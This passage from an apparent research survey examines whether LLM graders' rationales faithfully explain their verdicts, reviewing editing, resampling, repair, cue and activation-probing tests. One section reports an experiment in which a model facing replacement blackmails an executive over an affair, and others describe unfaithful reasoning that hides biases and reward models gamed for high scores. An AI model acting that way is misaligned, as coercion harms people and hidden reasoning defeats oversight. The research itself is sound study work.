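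However, the signal is far from reliable. In a small model that had seen a professor's supposed answer, the confidence measure ranked a random shortcut solution above a random honest one 78% of the time for maths and 64% for code, where guessing would give 50%. A solver can also be confident early because a problem is easy. A grader could likewise be confident early when comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one, so early confidence is stronger evidence of a shortcut when the two answers are close in quality.

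### Steps that look important

An experimenter who can make only a few edits has to choose which sentences to change, and reading the rationale is not a dependable way to choose. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important steps look with how much they change a problem solver's answer. They measured importance as

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

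V(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from text *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is that chance after it has also written step *a*. The team estimated both by having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similarly worded steps that checked for a mistake. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The other, which uncovered a sign error in a point's position, raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. Steps that shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare, and rarer on easy problems.

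Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but stayed well below the limit set by measurement noise. Training a model to do this helped considerably on solutions with wrong final answers, but much less on those with right ones. The team measured how much the problem solvers depended on the steps, not how much the models judging importance did.

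The finding is relevant to R-Align, which rewards a grader for naming the decisive factors in a reference explanation. It is probably hard to tell from the text whether those factors decided the grader's verdict, even though they may well be decisive for a person comparing the answers. RationaleRM's graders list their reasons in order of importance, which makes this convenient to test. An experimenter could calculate A(*s*, *a*) for each item and check whether the reasons at the top of the list affect the verdict most.

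### Resampling the grader's own text

A model may ignore inserted text only because the text is unlike anything it would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with reasoning models in an invented office scenario. The model, an assistant facing replacement, discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair, and sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns.

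Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail, and the models tended to ignore or quickly overwrite them. The team then had the models generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

The Einstein experiment seems to contradict this, because hand-written text had a very large effect there. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but they also inserted different content. Hao and colleagues inserted a decision, while most of the sentences inserted in the blackmail experiment only raised considerations. A stated decision may have an effect even when it is clumsily worded, while reasons may have to sound like the model's own.

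To use resampling on the presentation example, an experimenter would let the grader write its first few words, stop it, and have it continue from there 100 times, without adding any text of their own. Some continuations would mention A's empathy and others might begin with B's explanation of anxiety. Because they all start from the same text, chance alone determines which sentence comes next, so a difference in the verdicts that follow is an effect of that sentence.

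Resampling also measures the effect of a concluding sentence better than a simple correlation does. Macar and colleagues note that a model screening job applicants decided "no" in 99% of cases where its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no". Yet the sentence itself had almost no effect, because the text before it had already made "no" nearly certain.

The screening task is the closest their study comes to grading. Qwen3-8B read a résumé, reasoned about it and decided whether to offer an interview. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified made it more likely to say no. The researchers also changed only the applicant's name, to suggest a Black woman or a white man, and this changed which sentences the model tended to write. In a statistical analysis, those sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the link was statistically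 significant for only five of eight résumés. The model's reasoning almost never mentions such influences. This seems to be a real example of what happens with the imaginary grader, whose preference for the longer answer affects its verdict through a sentence about empathy.

Resampling is only a partial remedy, because it can't test rationales that the grader almost never writes. If all 100 continuations mention A's empathy, there are none without it to compare them with. Macar and colleagues chose résumés on which the model's decisions varied, so the method works best on close pairs and is of little use on obvious ones. It also takes a lot of compute, as they generated 100 continuations for every sentence in the blackmail experiments.

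A removed idea can also come back a few sentences later. The team therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer returned, then compared the outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and removing them made almost no difference, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. But keeping only the texts in which an idea never returns may also select texts that were going to end in a different decision anyway. For a grader, the texts that never mention empathy could be mostly those that were already going to favour B.

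### What cuts and unchanged verdicts leave open

Truncation has a separate weakness because it can also remove facts or calculations that the grader needs, and a grader used to writing five sentences may behave oddly after one. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured this in models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning came from disrupting the usual format.

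The study then compared the half-finished reasoning with filler alone. Keeping the first half of the original text consistently brought the decisions closer to those made after full reasoning, so the content mattered, but only modestly. In the presentation example, the corresponding control is a rationale of normal length that describes both answers neutrally, such as by saying that each responds to the user's message and offers some advice.

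An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the grader may have noticed and corrected the edit, or the remaining reasons may have been enough. In the Tips advertisements, the losing answer left out the product's name and exceeded the character limit. A grader that relied on both defects would keep its verdict if an experimenter deleted either reason. Deleting each reason separately and then all of them together would show whether the remaining reasons had been enough.

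The grader may also have decided before writing and then described its decision accurately, like the one that reacts to B's coldness. When Lanham and colleagues introduced their tests, they acknowledged that reasoning can come after the decision and still be faithful. To check for this, an experimenter has to change the answers themselves or examine the network's activations, as *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does for 41 graders.

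### Before and after reference training

The most useful experiment for judging reference rewards would run these tests on the same grader before and after training, but no published study appears to have done so. Lai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared their graders on agreement and accuracy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained graders on a stronger grader's reasoning and found them better for training other models, but that comparison doesn't measure whether the graders' verdicts follow their reasoning. The nearest before-and-after test, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), used problem solvers rather than graders.

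The experiment would be fairly easy to run with three versions of one model: one untrained, one trained with an outcome reward and one trained with a reference reward. Each version would judge every pair three times, once with reasons for A, once with reasons for B and once with neutral text of the same length. None of these texts would state a conclusion. If one version's verdicts followed the inserted reasons in 50% of pairs and another's in 60%, roughly 400 pairs per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Wang and colleagues already have 1,000 test pairs with human reasons.

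Reference training changes what a grader would naturally write, so inserted human-style reasons would look more familiar to the trained grader than to the untrained one. The blackmail experiments suggest that models respond more to familiar text. The trained grader could therefore follow the inserted reasons more often without relying any more on its own. Repeating the test on each grader with rationales resampled from that same grader would help rule this out.

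## Tests that change the answers being graded or the labels attached to them

To test reason dependence, an experimenter edits the answers instead of the rationale and lets the grader start again.

### Repairing the cited defect

Suppose a grader's rationale for preferring answer A is that B dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920. The experimenter changes only "1920" to "1919" in B and has the grader judge the pair again without seeing its first rationale. If the error decided the verdict, the grader should now choose B, or at least choose A less confidently. Moving the error into A makes the test stronger because it also gives the grader a reason to reject A.

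When two answers are close in quality, almost any edit can change the verdict. The experimenter therefore needs a control edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "signed" with "concluded" in the same sentence. If repairs change 40% of verdicts and control edits change 5%, the repaired facts account for about 35 percentage points.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two rates for a grader *J*, where *x* is the material being graded and T*x* is the edited version:

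S = P[*J*(*x*) = *J*(T*x*)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = P[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(T*x*)], over edits that change the correct verdict

A good grader scores high on both S and R. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect R.

### How often verdicts follow a relevant change

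Chen and colleagues measured both rates on seven graders that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more confident, such as by deleting "may". Human annotators decided which edits were relevant, meaning that they changed the correct verdict. Each grader gave a score, and the team set the cut-off so that it could compare graders at similar levels of S. The graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. All seven responded more to wider claims than to more confident ones, by 12.1 points overall.

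A second experiment found a similarly weak response in a single small grader, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took medical conversations that came with criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and the team checked the pairs by hand. The grader then passed or failed each answer separately.

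| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer, failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying answer, passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The grader's verdict reversed as expected in 37.7% of the 493 pairs, but even this figure overstates its ability, because guessing would also produce some of the expected reversals. The grader passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. A small model wrote the answers, so some may be mislabeled as satisfying or violating despite the check.

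Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. When the verdict didn't reverse, the answer usually failed both versions of the criterion. Failing both can be correct. If one version requires the correct dose and the other an incorrect dose, an answer that gives no dose should fail both. Reversing the answer is therefore a cleaner test than reversing the criterion.

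Neither experiment is a full repair test, because neither selected cases based on what a rationale cited. But if a verdict barely depends on a criterion, a rationale about that criterion is unlikely to explain the verdict, even if the rationale closely matches a reference.

### Reward models without the question

An earlier experiment removed the question altogether. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score step-by-step maths solutions without giving reasons. They had a reward model pick the best of several solutions and measured how often its choices were correct. The table gives the average on four maths benchmarks for two of their set-ups, each with a different reward model.

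| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 solutions | Llama 3.2 1B, 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Removing the question did little harm in the first set-up and erased about 3 of the 10 points gained in the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. But a model that looked only at coherence would choose the same solution whatever the question. In the second set-up, the wrong question erased the whole gain, so the reward models evidently compared the solution with the question when they had one. When the question was missing, they could probably infer much of it, since a full solution tends to repeat the question's numbers.

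Later work supports a narrower version of the concern. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) summarises 2026 experiments by Tiwari and colleagues on reward models that score individual reasoning steps. Changes of style correctly had no effect on the scores, but the models detected corrupted reasoning inconsistently. Models trained to maximise these scores could earn nearly perfect rewards while getting few answers right. The low sensitivity measured by Chen and colleagues fits this pattern, although their graders judged scientific claims rather than maths.

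### When one repair is not enough

A cited reason can be true even if fixing the problem it names doesn't change the verdict. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by exact rules, where it is possible to calculate what would change the outcome. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and already had a suitable home. Either fact alone required a refusal. Gemma 4 12B gave only the assets as the reason. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

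A set of facts is sufficient if those facts alone guarantee refusal, and minimal if none of them can be left out. Reversing the decision requires changing at least one fact in every minimal sufficient set. Here those sets are {assets} and {home}, so both facts have to change. If every set shared a fact, changing that one could be enough.

The same can happen with the two defects in the losing Tips advertisement, so an experimenter should repair cited defects together as well as separately. RationaleRM's lists of defects suit this test. If a grader still rejects an answer after every defect on its list has been repaired, something not on the list must be enough to cause the rejection.

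When a refusal had several independent reasons, citing one correct reason almost never gave the applicant a way to reverse it in six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined. Three language models graded explanations of such refusals on whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of them at least 4 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that an applicant could use to change the outcome from those that they couldn't (AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5). When the models were asked whether changing the cited facts would reverse the refusal, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

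Reference rewards likewise measure whether a reason matches the expected one, not whether changing the cited fact would change the verdict. Still, the models in this experiment explained a program's decisions, so the results don't measure how well a grader explains its own verdicts.

### Edits that the grader does not register

A low flip rate may also mean that the grader never noticed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban make this objection for graders that check written reasoning against an image. In their test, the reasoning contains a false claim about the image, and the experimenter edits the image to make the claim true. The score is

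G = F − N

where F is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, and N is the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

On their account, an edit can change the verdict only if it changes the reading of the image that the grader uses for its decision. If E is the share of cases in which that reading changes, then F ≤ E, and so G ≤ E. Suppose 40 of 100 edits change the grader's reading. At most 40 verdicts can flip. If 36 do, the flip rate is only 36%, but the verdict flipped in 90% of the cases where the reading changed.

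Khanbayov and Kurban estimate the missed edits with a second test, on the original image. The grader scores two texts, one with the true claim and one with the false claim, and D is how often it scores the true one higher. Under their assumptions, reading accuracy drops by D − G − N after the edit. With D = 80%, F = 45% and N = 5%, G is 40% and the drop is 35 points.

They tested nine graders. On the two datasets with the most reliable edits, the typical grader acted on only about 54% of the edits whose subject it could otherwise read. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision preferred the true claim for all 22 science questions but had a G of 0. Anyone who looked only at G would have concluded that the model ignored the images.

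This is a good reason not to treat a low flip rate as proof that a grader ignores the evidence. But the formula uses the reading that the verdict is based on, so an edit also counts as missed when the grader perceives the new detail but disregards it in its verdict. A high D therefore shows that the grader does not ignore the image entirely, though it may still ignore the repaired fact.

It is easier to check whether a grader noticed a correction when it writes reasons about text, because the new rationale usually shows this. If the rationale no longer mentions a wrong date but the grader still prefers A, the grader probably noticed the correction and preferred A anyway. If the rationale still lists "1920" as an error when the answer says "1919", the grader has misread the answer or is repeating a criticism it habitually makes. The bound also applies to text, but the formula for missed edits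 assumes that the verdict depends on a single detail, and a grader comparing two long answers normally weighs several.

### Changing what the rationale never mentions

The opposite of a repair test leaves the cited facts alone and changes a cue. An experimenter might add a redundant sentence to the Versailles answer, swap the order of the answers, or attach a label about where one came from. If the verdict changes and the rationale does not mention what was altered, the rationale has left out a cause of the verdict.

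In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *The Silent Judge*, with six graders and six kinds of invented labels. They swapped the labels on pairs of answers, measured the net change in each grader's choices, and counted how often its reasons mentioned the label. On creative writing, swapping labels about a story's date moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but its reasons never mentioned the date.

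Qwen3-235B also showed the opposite mismatch on factual questions. It mentioned one kind of label about the author in 46% of its reasons, but swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. So mentioning a label is not good evidence that it influenced the choice either. However, these graders had to give their choice before their reason, and graders that reason first might behave differently.

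Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured changes in verdicts and rationales separately. They built a dataset of 1,000 summaries and tested five small open models as graders. In most comparisons, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. The grader saw each pair under five conditions:

| Condition | Labels shown |
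|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | One summary labelled as a language model's, the other as a traditional program's |
| Flip | The same labels, reversed |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carried no information |
| Reveal-After | Reversed labels for a first verdict, then the Truth labels |

The label names fit only pairs in which the two summaries came from different kinds of system, so when a language model had written both, even the Truth labels were wrong about one of them.

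For verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the share choosing the favoured summary rose above its Blind level. They also divided this rise by the total movement towards any outcome, including ties. This ratio can be misleading because it is 1.00 whenever all the movement follows the label, even if only a few verdicts changed.

For rationales, they used only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They measured the distance between the old and new rationales as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their numerical representations. They also measured how often a rationale was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label.

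The team compared three ways of grading: a direct verdict, a verdict after instructions to consider four criteria, and their own procedure, Proof-Before-Preference. The table shows how often each grader chose the first summary, without labels and then with the Truth labels.

| Grader | Direct verdict | Four criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.0% → 100% | 9.7% → 68.0% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
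| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% → 86.0% | 11.0% → 66.0% | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0% → 100% | 20.6% → 92.0% | 9.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0% → 75.0% | 16.8% → 86.7% | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51.0% → 100% | 14.2% → 80.5% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

Labels had a very large effect under the first two methods. Asking for criteria made the graders more likely to call a tie when there were no labels, but adding labels then changed even more of their verdicts.

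It is less clear whether the graders responded to what the labels said. If they had, reversing the labels should have made them choose the other summary, but they mostly kept choosing the first one, in 80% of Gemma's direct verdicts and all of Mistral's. The paper describes this result in one place as following the misleading labels and in another as moving away from them. Placebo badges also shifted many verdicts, so the presence of labels may have mattered more than their content. When the two summaries were identical, the graders called a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite different labels.

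The results for rationales are weaker. The paper reports a distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations when the verdict stayed the same. Under the paper's formula, that would require a similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Alignment with the label was highest for Mistral, at about 0.43, but a text that leaned neither way could score about 0.5.

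Padding one summary with redundant text gave more believable results. It moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards the padded summary, and 9% to 14% of verdicts when graders considered the four criteria. The wording matched the cue in 30% to 55% of explanations for direct verdicts, and in 48% to 70% with the criteria. A grader that rewards length can therefore also praise it in the explanation, perhaps as thoroughness or detail.

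### Proof-Before-Preference

Proof-Before-Preference requires the grader to collect evidence before it states a preference. The grader first writes a short note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a quotation or a reference to a passage. It may not give a verdict while writing the notes or change them afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, adds up the scores with equal weight, and ranks the summaries. Its final justification must refer to the notes.

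With this procedure, padding changed at most 2% of verdicts. When the team corrected reversed labels, the graders changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 75% to 85% under the other two methods.

Much of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, the graders called a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, which left few verdicts for a label to change. Ties were usually right for these summaries, since two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 pairs a tie. The labels also had little effect on the pairs that graders decided. Mistral chose the first summary 93 times and the second 88 times without labels, and 90 and 85 times with them. But a grader also has to recognise a clearly better answer, which the tests of the procedure did not measure.

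The verdict may also depend on more than the locked notes. The prompt tells the grader to use only the notes, but the printed version still includes the summaries and their labels. A grader could write notes to suit a label, or use information outside its notes when it assigns scores. Removing the summaries and labels before scoring would prevent the second problem, and a repair test on a quoted passage would show whether the notes cite real causes of the verdict.

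### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned cue as evidence of unfaithful reasoning. They argue that a short text can't include all of a computation spread across a large network. An explanation that omits a hint may still describe other parts of the decision accurately. Their experiments tested models on multiple-choice questions.

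They selected cases in which a hint had changed a small model's answer. The usual test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful because they did not mention the hint. The team then sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention it:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C counts the ways to choose *k* samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More samples made little difference for two subtler kinds of hint.

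The rise for Gemma shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 81% of the time, even though any single explanation would leave it out 90% of the time. The detector was also unreliable. Judged against the team's own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

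Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that the written reasoning carried some of the hint's influence. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, *x* and *x*ₕ the question without and with the hint, and *c* and *c*ₕ the reasoning written in each case. (This *c* is a text, not the count above.) They measured

direct effect = E[*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

indirect effect = E[*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

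The professor's opinion had an indirect effect through the reasoning in all three small models, and the effect was clearly above zero even when the reasoning didn't mention the opinion. This shows that the answers depended on the text of the reasoning, but the text may still not show what shaped it, as in the film review about Iran.

Combining a cue test with a repair test can show whether a grader's rationale is incomplete or false. Suppose B would normally beat A by 2 points, but a factual error lowers B's score by 1.5 points and a favourable label raises A's score by 1 point. The grader prefers A and cites only the error.

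| | Error present | Error repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Label on A | A wins by 0.5 | B wins by 1 |
| No label | B wins by 0.5 | B wins by 2 |

Either removing the label or repairing the error reverses the verdict, so the rationale names one real cause and omits another. If the label were instead worth 3 points and the error nothing, A would win by 1 point with or without the error, and the same rationale would be false. Marioriyad and colleagues and Tapwal and colleagues did not repair the cited defects, so some of the rationales they tested may have been incomplete and others false.

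## Tests inside the network: probes, patching and steering

Editing a rationale or an answer shows whether the verdict changes, but not what happens inside the grader. When a grader's weights are public, researchers can also read and change the numbers its network computes before it gives a verdict.

### Layers, activations and three kinds of test

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers and use 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the list. An activation is one token's list at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token,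 and a higher logit means that token is more likely.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as which answer people preferred, from the grader's activations. Researchers train the probe without changing the grader.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α · *w*

Here *w* might be the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no" answer, and α sets the strength.

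Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a grader prefers an accurate answer A in the clean run. For the corrupt run, the experimenter plants an error in A, and the grader now prefers B. The experimenter then repeats the corrupt run, but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. With the logit for A minus the logit for B as the score, the normalized effect is

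(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the clean score is +3, the corrupt score −1 and the patched score +2, the effect is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three-quarters of the difference that the error made. An effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupt score unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean score completely. The ratio becomes meaningless when the clean and corrupt scores are almost equal.

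### Better judgments in the activations than in the verdicts

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, Microsoft Research, September 2026) compares graders' answers with what a probe can read inside the graders. They tested 50 open graders on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the designers made the worse answer look better on the surface.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
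|---|---|
| Verdict, answers in one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Averaging over both orders cancels position bias. It lowered accuracy here because position bias had partly hidden a preference for longer answers.

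Since the shorter answer was usually the better one, a probe could score well just by learning length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed everything that nine surface features could predict, including length, position and formatting. The remaining 68.6% is a fairer estimate of how much the activations reveal about quality, though other surface features could still contribute. The probe's advantage over the order-averaged verdicts also varies a lot between benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts the label, the probe matched 54.8% of labels and the verdicts matched 54.5%.

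For 41 of the graders, they also replaced the activation at the position where the grader gives its verdict with the one from a run with the two answers swapped. They tried this patch at ten depths, one at a time. In the median grader, it first changed most verdicts 58% of the way through the layers. Applying the network's own output step directly to the activations did not usually reveal the verdict until about 91%. These depths are rough, because each grader was tested on only 8 to 12 pairs. The successes at earlier layers are the informative ones, because the last layer's activation alone determines the output, and a patch there must succeed whenever the swapped run gave a different verdict.

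Other interventions showed that surface features influence verdicts. Switching off a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction that tracked answer length changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels did not improve, so reducing the bias did not make the graders' verdicts reflect the better judgment in their activations.

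These graders apparently wrote no reasons before their verdicts, since the researchers read each verdict from the logits at the position where the grader would give it. An appendix table lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", but the paper doesn't explain the measurement, so the value is weak evidence about graders that write a rationale.

### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. The first is that information is decodable, meaning a probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that an activation influences the verdict, meaning that changing the activation changes the verdict. The third and strongest is that the grader used the decoded information to reach its own verdict. They establish the first two and leave the third open.

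Changing the verdict with a patch does not show that the grader uses what the probe decoded, because the patch replaces the whole list of numbers and may act through something else in it. Steering targets a single direction, but it can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. In line with the difference between influence and use, graders whose verdicts changed at an earlier depth did not gain more from the probe (correlation 0.06).

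If a grader's activations reveal that response B ignores an instruction but its verdict doesn't reflect this, training with reference rewards could teach the grader to mention the flaw and use it in the verdict, or only to mention it. Probing the grader before and after training would help distinguish these outcomes. If the grader learns to use the flaw, its verdicts should agree more closely with the probe's results.

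### How an error reaches the rating

Two other studies traced how a grader arrives at its output. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examined Themis and Prometheus, two graders that rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Both were prompted to output only the number, so neither wrote reasons.

Vasava and Jiang used GPT-4o to insert a single error into each summary, such as a misspelling, a wrong name or a wrong number. They then patched activations from the clean summary into the run with the error. In the first few layers, patching the MLPs mainly had an effect at the altered word. Around layers 13 to 15 in Themis, attention carried information about the error to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

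This is good evidence that a rating can respond to a particular defect and not just to a summary's general appearance. But Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the error changed the expected rating by at least 0.05. About 25% to 40% of pairs with readability errors and 50% to 70% of pairs with factual errors passed this filter. The results therefore leave out the many errors that had little or no effect on the rating.

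The pair also ran the tests on Llama 3 8B, the model Themis was made from. Llama already moved information about errors in much the same way, though its ratings became readable two layers later than Themis's. Training it as a grader had mostly adjusted an existing process. If reference training also makes small adjustments, researchers will need to compare the same model before and after training to see what changed.

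In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated why a grader's judgment can depend on the format of its answer. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The prompts ended with "Rating:" or "Answer:", so these graders wrote no reasons either.

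In five models, the team traced which connections mattered for ratings and which mattered for labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the connections common to both formats the Latent Evaluator, and the others Task Formatters. To test whether the Latent Evaluator carries the judgment, they recorded its activations on a prompt that deserved five stars and inserted them into a prompt that would normally receive a negative label. The table shows how often the label became positive.

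| Model | Sentence similarity | Logical entailment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are what a shared evaluation would produce. The transfer usually failed for the other models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to formatters that cannot read the inserted pattern, but acknowledge that the pattern itself may depend on the format.

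Steering worked more widely. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised the average entailment rating to between 4.2 and 5.0 in all five models, while random directions of the same size lowered ratings in the one model where the team tried them. But a direction taken from yes-or-no prompts did not reliably raise ratings, so the direction that worked may partly represent a high number as well as a favourable judgment.

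One possible simple explanation for rationales that agree with verdicts is that the grader evaluates the answers once, then expresses the result first as reasons and then as a verdict. Feldhus and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning works this way.

### An early layer is not an early moment in the text

The network runs through all of its layers for every token, so a change at 58% of depth doesn't mean the grader decided about halfway through the rationale. If a 32-layer grader writes a 100-token rationale, it completes all 32 layers for each of those tokens before it starts on the verdict. Layer 19 at the verdict's position therefore comes after the whole rationale. To find out whether a grader decided before writing, researchers have to examine an earlier token, whichever layer they choose.

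The same caution applies to *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, October 2026), whose graders did write reasons first. Three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before giving a verdict. On 534 answer pairs from JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed which one the graders preferred 31.5% to 50.4% of the time. The researchers trained probes to predict these flips from the activation just before the verdict, using only the first order.

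The probes ranked a random flipping pair above a random stable one 62% of the time for Llama and 85% for Qwen3 8B, where guessing would give 50%. A baseline that combined the grader's stated confidence, its verdict logits, its choice and the answers' lengths scored 6 to 11 points lower. The probes also worked on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, without retraining.

Because the probe reads the activation after the rationale, it can't show whether sensitivity to order arose before, during or after the writing of the rationale. The baseline also left out the rationale's text. If graders write more hesitantly about pairs that flip, a classifier that read only their words might predict flips just as well. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, not that it influences the verdict. Probes at the last token before the rationale and after each of its sentences could show when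 the verdict became predictable.

### Answers decoded before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (March 2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer before the model wrote its reasoning. They studied five small instruction-tuned models as problem solvers, not graders. The models reasoned and then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The researchers placed the probe at the last token before the reasoning, the final colon of "Let's think step by step:".

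In a separate test, the team replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with a version that pointed to the wrong answer without stating it. The ranges cover the five models. An AUC of 1 means the probe separates the two answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| Task | Probe's AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 52–78% |
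| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 18–40% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to improve accuracy the most. Models probably work out much of the answer to such questions as they write.

The anachronism results show that an answer can be predictable in advance and still depend on the reasoning text. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning rarely changed them, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half. The models seem to have leaned strongly towards an answer at the start, but the reasoning could override that. A grader might likewise lean towards A before writing and change its verdict if its reasons favour B.

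Another possibility, which Cox and colleagues suggest, is that the probe decodes general concepts, such as impossibility, rather than a decision. An observer can infer the answer from those concepts. In a grader, a probe might detect the concept that B is cold, which the grader could use in its rationale, its verdict or both.

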